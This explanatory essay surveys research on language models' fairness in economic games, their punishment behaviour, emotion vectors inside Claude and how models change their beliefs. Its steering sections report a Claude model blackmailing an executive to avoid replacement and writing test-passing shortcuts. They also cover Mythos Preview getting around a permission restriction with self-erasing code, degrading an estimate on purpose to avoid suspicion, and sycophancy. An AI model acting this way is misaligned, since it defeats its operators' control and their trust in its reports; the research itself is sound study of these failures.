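If a model understands that responders can refuse an offer in the ultimatum game, it should offer at least as much there as it gives in the dictator game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested this with ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They adapted an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in northeast India, where low wages made very large stakes affordable. The villagers divided sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and collected about 150 answers from each model in each condition.

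Only five of the models offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish the games, but the wording of the prompts may have contributed to the result. Both prompts included the point that small offers leave the proposer with more money, but the ultimatum prompt had a longer argument for small offers, with the added reason that a responder who wants money should accept anything. A model that followed this argument would offer less in the ultimatum game.

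DeepSeek-R1 came closest to pure self-interest. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. In its written reasoning, it worked out how little it could offer without being refused.

Repeated games offer another way to remove the strategic motive. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Cooperating early can encourage the other player to cooperate later. That incentive disappears in the last round, so a strategic player defects.

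*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on this game and 37 others. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with the usual 10–20% for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Gemini's cooperation therefore looks strategic, while Claude's looks more like a norm or concern for the other player. Affonso notes, however, that Claude may just not have applied backward induction.

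Cooperative models weren't noticeably less demanding when they bargained, which is a reason to doubt that "fairness" is one trait that any of these games can measure.

### Choosing the human baseline

Polachek and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 offered 45% on average, far more than the 19% offered by the villagers in Andersen and colleagues' study. The villagers' offers were low partly because Andersen and colleagues wrote the instructions to encourage low offers, so that they could study how responders reacted. People usually offer just over 40% on average, which is close to GPT-5.1's figure. Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20%, about the same as the villagers but low by the usual standard.

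Giving the villagers and the models the same instructions is still the right way to compare them, and it revealed differences that don't depend on the average offer. As the stakes rose, the villagers offered a smaller share. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same steady decline, and its offers averaged 2%. Nearly all the models offered less when told that they already had 493 rupees, whereas prior earnings had no significant effect on people's offers.

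Asking models to act like humans can change their choices, but it doesn't necessarily make those choices human-like. Polachek and colleagues' prompts already told the models to respond as if they were human. When the researchers repeated that instruction near the end, seven of the ten models offered more, though the repetition added no new information. Ma found that giving models human personas didn't make their dictator choices human-like. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned models greedy, fair or selfless characters in an ultimatum game with several rounds. The greedy and selfless players fell short of the divisions the researchers expected. However, the researchers based those expected ranges, such as at least 70% for a greedy proposer, on earlier literature rather than on results from people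 playing the same game.

Recent consumer chatbots come closer to the usual baseline. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, and none showed the extreme patterns. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40–50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

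Gu suggests that further training on human feedback has made models behave as if they were human. A simpler possibility is that Gu tested different models from Araujo and Uhlig. Five of Araujo and Uhlig's six were open models that could run on a consumer laptop, and the two smallest were the most generous. Even closely related models can differ a lot. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% in one study and GPT-5.1 offered 45% in another, under different prompts. A claim about how AI divides money therefore needs to specify the model and the prompt.

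### Estimating envy and guilt in models

An average offer can't show whether a player dislikes being behind or being ahead. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the dislike of being behind (α) and of being ahead (β) separately for Google's Gemma-7B. The model played the ultimatum game with totals from 2 to 10 and could offer only whole numbers. They estimated α from the lowest offer the model usually accepted and β from its average offer.

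In Fehr and Schmidt's model, α measures aversion to having less than the other player, and β measures aversion to having more. Gemma's α was 0.454 and its β was 0.542, compared with typical human values of 0.6–1.0 and 0.2–0.3. Its choices therefore seemed to show a stronger aversion to having more than to having less, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people.

The value of α is doubtful. A responder with an α of 0.454 would reject offers below about 24% of the total (0.454 / 1.908), but Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted practically any positive offer. If Gemma accepts 1 out of 10, its α can be at most 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, and might be zero. With a total of 4, the smallest positive offer is already 25%, so an unenvious responder can make the same choices as one with an α of 0.5. Small totals and whole-number offers can therefore make a model look more envious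 than it is.

The estimate of β has a different weakness. It is based on the average offer, but a selfish proposer who expects responders to refuse anything below 45% will offer about 45%, and this caution will be counted as guilt. Dictator choices would be better evidence because the recipient cannot refuse.

*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen, 2025), a broader study of GPT-4o, found the same reversal. It used ultimatum games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas, and asked the model about its expectations as well as its actions, which helps to separate guilt from caution. The study estimated that GPT-4o was about as envious as people (α of 0.18, against 0.16 for people) but much more averse to having the larger share (β of 0.67, against 0.24).

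The human α of 0.16 here is far below the 0.6–1.0 that Corazzini and colleagues used. GPT-4o would look unusually free of envy by the higher benchmark. The finding that models have a high β is more reliable, because the two human benchmarks for β roughly agree.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) also estimated stronger inequity aversion in open models than experiments usually find in people. Most of the models split the money about equally in dictator-style games. The models kept more when the researchers disguised the social side of the task, for instance by presenting it as a currency exchange.

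That change isn't necessarily a defect, because norms depend on the situation. People don't expect a customer at an exchange counter to share their money equally with the clerk. It is more worrying when a model's choices change even though the situation stays the same. Cook and colleagues also found systematic differences of this kind when they switched the description from the first person to the third.

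Inequity aversion may also be the wrong theory for some models. *Uncovering the Fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafaï, 2025) found that altruism explained GPT-4o's choices in the dictator game better than inequity aversion did. The two motives are hard to tell apart when the recipient gets exactly what the dictator gives up, because both can lead to an equal split. To separate them, a tester can triple every dollar the dictator gives. An altruist may then keep giving after the recipient has more, while someone who dislikes inequality will stop when the two have equal amounts.

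### Are the models recalling published experiments?

The ultimatum game is among the most famous experiments in economics, and language models' training data probably includes hundreds of accounts of it. A model that offers 40% of the money might be repeating what those accounts say people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises the possibility that models refuse offers in human-like patterns because the training data covers the game so well.

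Araujo and Uhlig think recall of training text played little or no part in their results, judging by the reasons the models gave. But a model can draw on that text without mentioning it. Cook and colleagues found references to the economics literature in other models' written reasoning, and in Polachek and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned that proposers in many experiments offer around 30–40%.

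The offers are better evidence of whether a model is relying on recall. A model recalling the experiments would offer 40–50%, and one recalling the textbook solution would offer close to zero, as GPT-5 mini often did. Neither would give away 92%. Recall therefore explains the most human-like offers better than the strangest ones.

A direct test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer makes sense. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with 12 open models. In its altered ultimatum game, a responder who refused an offer received 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing, so a responder who wants the most points should refuse anything below 40. Every model received the same fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50.

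Only one model put its threshold where the new payoffs required, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Two others moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Three never developed a threshold. One developed a threshold only after the payoffs changed, at the usual human level.

A threshold other than 40 could in principle come from fairness instead of recall. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, refusing leaves the responder ahead, and guilt lowers its value from 0.4 to 0.4(1 − β). An inequity-averse responder should then accept a share of at least

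(α + 0.4(1 − β)) / (1 + 2α)

With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. The size of the increase depends on α and β, but the threshold rises whenever β is below 1. Fairness could therefore explain why a model raised its threshold by the wrong amount, but not why it lowered it.

Recall of the published results doesn't explain all of these failures either. A model repeating them would refuse low offers about as often as people do, and most of the models that failed didn't. They seem not to have connected the payoffs to their choices in any consistent way. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better.

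A norm learned from other people's behaviour is still a norm. Children learn to share by watching others and being told to, and few adults who split a bill equally have worked out why. On Bicchieri's account, following a norm even requires beliefs about what others do. A norm differs from a memorised result in how it carries over to new cases. Someone who has learned to share fairly will notice when refusing an offer no longer costs them anything, or when one person did most of the work, and will reconsider what is fair.

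## Emotion as a sign of values and as a cause of action

A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game loses money, and psychologists explain such rejections partly by anger at the low offer. The anger shows that responders care about how others treat them, and it also leads them to reject the offer. Researchers have looked for both connections in language models. Some ask models to rate their own emotions during a game, and others change patterns inside a model and observe its behavior.

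### What an emotion reveals

Appraisal theory holds that an emotion comes from evaluating how an event bears on one's concerns. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) write that people evaluate, among other things, whether the event is new, whether it matters to them, whether they can control it, and whether they or someone else caused it. Different evaluations produce different emotions, so the same event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent. Emotions are evidence of values because someone who didn't care about the outcome would have no reason to feel anything.

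Suppose that Ben records ten of Ana's finished orders as his own. Ana tells the manager, who cancels Ben's bonus. If Ana feels guilty, she sees the lost bonus as harm that she caused, and her guilt suggests that she values loyalty to a colleague or care for his welfare. If she feels angry with Ben, she sees the false record as a wrong that he committed, and her anger suggests that she values honesty or fair credit for work. The two emotions also lead to different actions. Guilt motivates people to repair damage, as Goldenberg and Gross note, while anger motivates them to confront someone. A guilty Ana might offer Ben part of her own bonus, and an angry Ana might demand an apology. (She could also feel both.)

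An emotion depends on beliefs as well as values. If Ana learned that a software fault had moved the orders to Ben's account, her anger would probably disappear, although her values hadn't changed. A tester therefore needs to know what someone thinks happened before inferring their values from how they feel about it. Some emotions are also unrelated to the event. *Sparks of Rationality* cites experiments in which sad people refused more unfair offers than happy or neutral people, even though the offers hadn't caused their sadness. Most of the models tested in the same paper also refused more offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust. These shifts show that emotion can affect a choice, but the sadness itself is not evidence of how much anyone values fairness.

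*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) groups moral emotions by whose conduct they concern. Guilt, shame and embarrassment are about one's own conduct, and suggest that a person has made a rule their own. Anger, contempt and disgust are about other people's conduct, and drive people to enforce rules. The boundary isn't strict, because people can feel ashamed of someone close to them. When 871 people judged how observers would react to everyday norm violations, guilt and shame made up about 19% of the emotions they expected from the wrongdoer's family and close friends, and about 9% of those they expected from strangers. In six language models' predictions, the share for family and close friends was only 4–11%. If Ben had a brother, the models would tend to predict that the brother would condemn Ben rather than feel ashamed of him.

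### Recognising, expressing, acting on and feeling an emotion

A model can recognise anger in an email from Ana. It can express anger by replying that Ben's behaviour is outrageous. It can have an internal state that functions like anger by making the model more likely to confront or punish someone. And it might feel angry, if language models have experiences.

These four things can occur separately. An actor expresses rage without being moved to hurt anyone, and a furious employee may hide the anger and look for another job. According to *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), most research on models has tested their knowledge of emotions, and models outscore people on some standard tests of emotional intelligence. A high score doesn't show that emotion affects the model's own decisions. To predict what a model will do, a developer mainly needs to know about internal states that influence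 its behaviour. Whether the model feels anything matters for how people ought to treat it, and is much harder to find out.

Psychologists commonly rate emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Joy is pleasant and intense, contentment is pleasant and calm, and sadness is unpleasant but usually less intense than panic. These two numbers are easy to compare between people and models, but they leave a lot out. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, and a strong pang of guilt might get similar ratings. In Ana's case, valence and arousal might not show whether she was angry with Ben or blamed herself, which we would need to know to infer her values.

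### Paying to punish unfairness towards someone else

In third-party punishment, a person gives up something of their own to punish someone for treating another person unfairly. Researchers often use it to study moral anger because the punisher was not the victim and gets nothing in return.

In the game that Liu and colleagues used, two players have earned 30 points together, and Player 1 decides how to split them. The split is either equal or favours Player 1, from 16–14 up to 20–10. An observer with 10 points of their own sees the split and either accepts it or pays to reduce Player 1's points to zero. The price varies from 0 to 9 points, and Player 2 keeps their points either way. Each respondent played 60 rounds, one for every combination of split and price. Before and after each choice, they rated their valence and arousal from −100 to 100.

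Punishment in this game doesn't make the two players more equal. After a 16–14 split they are two points apart, and punishing leaves them with 0 and 14. Even after a 20–10 split, the gap is ten points whether or not the observer punishes. An observer who only wanted to narrow the gap would therefore never pay to punish, but one who was angry with Player 1 or wanted to uphold a norm of equal sharing might.

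The main experiment compared 1,017 people with 4,068 model agents. Liu and colleagues created the agents by giving each of four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) 1,017 personas, each matching one participant's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. A follow-up experiment added 142 people, for a total of 1,159.

All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing are the probability of punishing divided by the probability of accepting. These odds were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. In a situation where a person would punish half the time, these three models would therefore punish about 92%, 97% and 98% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's estimated odds were so high that it was almost certain to punish.

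The models' punishment was also almost all-or-nothing. It jumped as soon as the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high, whereas people punished more as the split became more unequal. Cost reduced punishment less in the models than in people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was more expensive. The human participants punished less when the price went up, even though a point was worth only 0.01 yuan to them and they could keep at most 6 yuan over the whole game. This is a reason to doubt that cost affected the models less because they have no use for points.

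In response to unfair splits, the models reported emotions that were 19 to 48 points more unpleasant on the valence scale than those people reported. In three of the models, valence was also more strongly correlated with punishment than it was in people. After adjusting for cost, the correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. The same three models reported a larger improvement in mood than people did after punishing rather than accepting.

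Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision and estimated how much each factor contributed to its predictions. For people, the unfairness of the split contributed 34%, cost 31%, valence 21% and arousal 14%. Valence contributed the most for o3-mini (43%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41%), which are reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. By this measure, they were more emotion-driven than the other two models, but they also took more account of cost, and their overall pattern was closer to the human one.

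A strong correlation between ratings and choices doesn't show that emotion caused the choices. A model that follows the rule "unequal splits are bad and deserve punishment" would rate every unequal split negatively and punish it. People's ratings and choices have more separate causes, including boredom and how much they want the money.

#### Does reporting an emotion change the decision?

Liu and colleagues therefore varied whether respondents had to report their emotions. Their introduction describes this as random assignment, but their methods section describes comparing the same respondents with and without ratings. Each model agent played the game both ways. Seventy-six people made five choices without ratings, ten with them, and five more without. Another 66 people did simple sums on the same kind of grid instead of rating their emotions.

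Reporting emotions made people punish more, and the effect persisted after the reports stopped. The people who did sums showed no such change. This control matters because everyone met the conditions in the same order and might have become harsher through practice or impatience. Reporting emotions also made the models punish more. The increase was larger than in people for GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models, and about the same for o3-mini.

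Because the models' two conditions were separate runs with the same personas, the difference can't come from one kind of agent being harsher than another. But the experiment doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' broader conclusions that an intermediate emotional state may produce the decision, and that the link between emotion and punishment isn't merely a pattern inherited from the training text. Once a model has written that its valence is −60, that number becomes part of the text it uses to decide, and in human writing, people who say they are upset often go on to punish someone. The models also had no equivalent of the sums, so we can't tell whether a different question would have had the same effect.

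### Whether newer models are as punitive

All four models are now old; even the version of DeepSeek-R1 dates from May 2025. *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has since tested ten models on a similar game, and its August 2026 version includes GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Moderately capable models punished too much, while the most capable ones were closer to human leniency. If this trend holds, the models in *Outraged AI* punished severely partly because of their generation.

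The two papers appear to use the same 1,017 people as their human baseline, so the newer paper is not independent evidence about how people behave. These people were under 24 on average, and more than 80% were from China. A model that matches them may be harsher or more lenient than people elsewhere.

Recent models still predict that people will be punitive. Rai and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 450 norm violations. People thought that family and close friends would do nothing about 22% of the time, and strangers about 60%. All six models predicted more gossip, confrontation and other sanctions than people did, and their predictions were less accurate for more distant observers. These predictions don't show that the models are punitive themselves, since a model could predict that strangers will gossip and still advise against it. But when the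 researchers asked what observers should do, the models tended to shift from gossip to verbal confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint.

Small open models can also be punitive when they play against one another. Bin Tareaf had groups of agents contribute points to a common pot and let them spend points to punish other members. The agents used punishment in a median of 97% of runs. Contributions fell furthest in the groups whose models spent the most on punishment (a correlation of −0.84 across 11 models), while the two models that never punished kept their contributions steady. Punishment may have discouraged the agents from contributing, or they may have punished more because contributions were falling. Punishment is usually defended as a way to sustain cooperation, but it did not do so here.

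### Finding emotion concepts inside Claude

A model's reports and choices can't show what happens inside it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied this directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers. These numbers are its internal activity. The researchers wanted to find which pattern in them corresponds to each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character experiences that emotion, and then fed the stories back to Claude and recorded its internal activity. The pattern for an emotion, called its vector, is roughly

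emotion vector = average activity for that emotion's stories − average activity across all emotions

They also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had more to do with things like topic or style.

To check the vectors, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. This happened even when the user said they felt great, so the "afraid" vector was not just reflecting the user's mood. This is close to what appraisal theory describes, because the response depended on what the event meant for someone's safety.

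The researchers then looked for the main dimensions along which the 171 vectors differed. The largest (26% of the variation) ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the next largest (15%) separated serene emotions from more excited ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the first dimension correlated at 0.81 with ratings of valence, and positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

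These correlations show that Claude has learned which emotions people consider similar. They don't show that it has any emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by them, since even much simpler text analysis might find the same arrangement. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found it in two small open models too. The correlations with valence reached 0.76 and 0.83, but those with arousal never exceeded 0.45 and depended heavily on which model had written the stories. (These are the highest values from dozens of layers, which makes them look somewhat better than a figure from one layer chosen in advance.)

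### Steering Claude's choices

Finding a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes:

steered activity = original activity + strength × emotion vector

If one of the numbers is 2.0 and the vector has 0.6 in the same position, steering at a strength of 0.5 changes it to 2.3. (In practice, researchers also scale the vector to suit the model's usual level of activity.)

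Sofroniew and colleagues first tested Claude's preferences. They wrote 64 activities, had Claude choose one activity from every pair, and gave each an Elo score, a chess rating that rises with each win. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

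They then steered Claude while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of winning against an equally rated rival is 50%, and a change of *D* points makes it

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A gain of 212 raises an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 lowers it from 50% to 15%. These are large effects on Claude's stated preferences, but Claude did not have to carry out any of the activities.

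#### Blackmail and cheating

The blackmail test came closer to measuring behavior. Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, according to Anthropic's summary of the study (2026). The released version rarely does so.

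The "desperate" vector became very active as Claude considered how little time it had left and decided to blackmail the executive. Goldenberg and Gross report that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and that steering the other way reduced it to zero. Moderate steering towards "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong steering led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common too, as if Claude had become less hesitant.

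In another test, Claude was asked to write programs that met impossible requirements. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than any proper solution could. Claude noticed that the lists used to check its program had something in common, and wrote a shortcut that passed the checks but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and subsided once the shortcut had passed. Across similar tasks, steering with "desperate" made such cheating more common, and steering with "calm" made it rarer.

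Claude's emotional tone was a poor guide to whether it would cheat. When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, Claude cheated more often, with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, cheating increased just as much, but Claude's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Someone who read only the text could have missed that vector's influence.

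Pleasant emotions can also make a model behave badly. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* notes that activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" led to sycophancy, in which Claude agreed with users when it shouldn't have.

The study compares Claude with people only in how they arrange emotions. The blackmail test has no human baseline, so we don't know whether desperation affects Claude more or less than it would affect an employee in the same position.

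### Is a represented concept an emotion?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of emotional people and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even the claim of functional emotions is too strong. A novelist needs a concept of desperation to write about a desperate character, but can use that concept without being desperate.

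One of their arguments is that human emotions don't have fixed signatures in the brain. Brain activity during fear varies between people and between occasions, because people construct each emotion anew from their appraisal of the situation. So they think a single, consistent "afraid" vector is more like the meaning of a word than like fear. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over 1,200 stories for each emotion, and an average yields one pattern however much the individual cases vary.

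Goldenberg and Gross also argue that Claude's vectors have narrower effects than emotions do. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. In their view, the vectors only change what Claude is likely to write next, as any other feature of the text would. They would accept that a model had emotions if its internal states produced sustained changes across several kinds of processing, even if it had no body or conscious feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting emotional state in Claude. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a fictional character's. An active "angry" vector may therefore reflect something Claude is reading about rather than anything it cares about.

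A developer who wants to predict a model's behavior still needs to know what its internal states cause, whatever we call them. If strengthening an internal pattern makes blackmail more than three times as common, the pattern matters even if it is only a concept.

This reply is stronger if the effect doesn't depend on emotional words in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested this by having models write about visits to two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had the model process the text again, steering it towards a pleasant or unpleasant state only during the passages about one of the zones. They turned the steering off before the model chose a zone. The visible text was the same in every condition, so any difference in the choices had to come from stored results of the model's earlier processing.

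Five of the seven open models clearly favoured a zone more when the steering had been more positive. Random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects. In the one model whose training stages the researchers compared, the effect was nearly absent before post-training and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The experiment also helps with the question that *Outraged AI* left open, because it shows that a valenced state can influence a choice without the model first writing a rating. But it used different models and a different task, so it doesn't show that such a state caused the punishments.

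Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool for cancelling the steering, without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under random patterns. In one reply, it both cancelled the steering and denied having personal experiences.

Although this resembles an animal escaping something unpleasant, the model seems to have learned that the zone was good or bad, rather than that it had itself enjoyed or suffered the visit. When the text described visits by someone called Maya instead of the model, steering during her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. It also changed the model's predictions about a person who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether these states involve any experience.

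#### Emotions or situations

The emotion vectors might not be the real causes, which is a more serious problem for the reply. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that models represent kinds of situation, such as having few options left or being watched. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector obtained from stories about desperation will partly represent the situation. Steering with it would then work only as long as the emotion and the situation occur together.

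Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of destructive actions in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for pleasant emotions made the model more destructive, and vectors for unpleasant ones made it less so. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that negative emotions such as desperation drive bad behaviour. A vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoia". Peiris thinks that both put the model into a cautious, risk-aware context.

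Someone who believes in functional emotions can answer that different emotions have different effects. Fear makes people cautious and desperation makes them reckless, though both are unpleasant. Appraisal theory also brings the two explanations closer together, because a large part of being desperate is seeing that something matters and that there is no acceptable way out. The remaining dispute is whether the emotion words cover everything that matters for the model's conduct.

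The same emotion word may also predict different things in different models. In a pilot with only four prompts, *Under Pressure* (2026) steered two small models that had to choose between a proper solution and a shortcut. A "calm" vector lowered the larger model's probability of taking the shortcut from about 52% to 45%, but raised the smaller model's from 16% to 27%. A developer can't assume that a "calm" vector will make a model behave better without testing it on that model.

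Peiris proposes that Anthropic could measure emotion vectors in episodes it has already recorded. In one, Mythos Preview got around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself. In another, it deliberately made an estimate less precise so that its accuracy wouldn't look suspicious. Anthropic's report describes other internal patterns that were active during these episodes, including ones related to concealment, but gives no results for the emotion vectors. If those were flat, monitoring for desperation would miss this kind of concealment.

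## Belief change, tested by argument, pressure and self-persuasion

Most of the tests described so far measure a model's values once. In practice, people argue with assistants, and two models that give the same first answer may give very different ones a few replies later. Suppose a model advises the manager to give Ana $700 and Ben $300, in proportion to their orders. The manager might then show it records proving that the software credited 20 of Ben's orders to Ana. Or the manager might add nothing new and keep repeating that $500 each would be better. Or the manager might ask the model to write a memo defending equal bonuses, and afterwards ask for its own opinion.

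The model could change its answer to $500 in all three cases. In the first, it has a good reason, because the corrected records show that each worker finished 50 orders. In the second, it has yielded to social pressure, and in the third, it may have adjusted its opinion to fit something it did. Users can't rely on a value that a model abandons whenever someone objects twice, but they couldn't rely on a model that ignored the corrected records either. A tester therefore needs to know both what a model answers and what changes its answers.

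A change of mind usually means less in a language model than in a person, because talking to a model doesn't alter what it learned in training. What is said earlier in a conversation affects the model's later answers, but that influence ends when the user starts a new conversation, unless the system stores notes from the old one.

### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief. It starts from the odds, which are the probability that the belief is true divided by the probability that it is false, and multiplies them by a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence:

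new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a model is 70% confident that Ana finished more orders than Ben. It then reads a note in which a supervisor credits Ben with more, and such a note is twice as likely if the model's belief is false as if it is true.

new odds = (70 / 30) × (1 / 2) = 35 / 30

The new probability is 35 / (35 + 30), or about 54%.

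Now suppose that the model gets no note. Instead the manager, whose opinion it has already taken into account, says again that Ben finished more. People who have taken a position tend to repeat it whether or not they are right, so the repetition is about equally likely either way. The ratio is 1, and the model should remain 70% confident. (The manager's first objection may have been real evidence, if the manager had seen the records.)

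This rule applies to beliefs that can be true or false. Whether Ana should get $700 also depends on how much output ought to count compared with helping a colleague, and probability theory doesn't settle that. An argument can still give someone a good reason to change their mind, for example by pointing out something they overlooked, but there is no agreed formula for how much their view should change.

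*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to separate rational updating from sycophancy, or undue agreement with a user. It measures how far a model shifts towards the user's view beyond its response to the evidence, and how far this extra shift takes it from a consistent Bayesian answer. Neither measure requires the tester to know the correct answer, so both are useful for questions without a known one.

The effect of sycophancy on accuracy depended on whether a model already overreacted or underreacted to evidence. In the example with the note, the correct answer is 54%. A model that overreacts and drops to 45% becomes less accurate if sycophancy takes it down to 40%. A model that underreacts and stops at 62% becomes more accurate if sycophancy takes it to 57%, though only because the manager's opinion happened to move it toward the correct answer. Most of the models tested made significantly larger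 errors because of sycophancy when they were already overreacting.

### Changing a belief to fit an action

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort said to arise when a person's beliefs and actions conflict. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to relieve it, sometimes by changing the belief. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describe a man who condemns animal cruelty while eating a steak. He could stop eating meat, but he might find it easier to decide that ethically farmed meat does no real harm.

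In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a boring task was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who got $20 did. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was reason enough to lie but $1 was not, so the people paid $1 came to believe what they had said.

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. In the induced-compliance experiment, participants write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write it. Everyone then rates their opinion on the topic. The textbook result is that people move towards the essay's position mainly when they feel they chose to write it, because people who were told to write it can blame the instruction.

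#### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each of the first study's 150 runs, the model wrote an essay supporting Vladimir Putin, an essay opposing him, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point scales. Its ratings shifted toward the position it had argued.

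The second study had 900 runs and varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice. In half of the runs, the researchers told it that it could freely choose which side to take, but that they already had plenty of essays for one side and an essay for the other would be more useful. In the rest, they demanded an essay for a particular side. The table gives the shifts from the matching control group, measured in standard deviations of the ratings across the whole study, with Cohen's *d* in brackets.

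| Essay | Shift without choice | Shift with apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 (*d* = 2.0) | +1.24 (*d* = 2.7) |
| Against Putin | −0.81 (*d* = 1.4) | −1.09 (*d* = 1.8) |

Giving GPT-4o an apparent choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions. The model could have written better essays when it had a choice, and so persuaded itself more. To test this, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate 600 essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings barely reduced the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has an analogue of the human drive for consistency, and even of a sense of self, since choice should matter only to something that treats an action as its own. They don't claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

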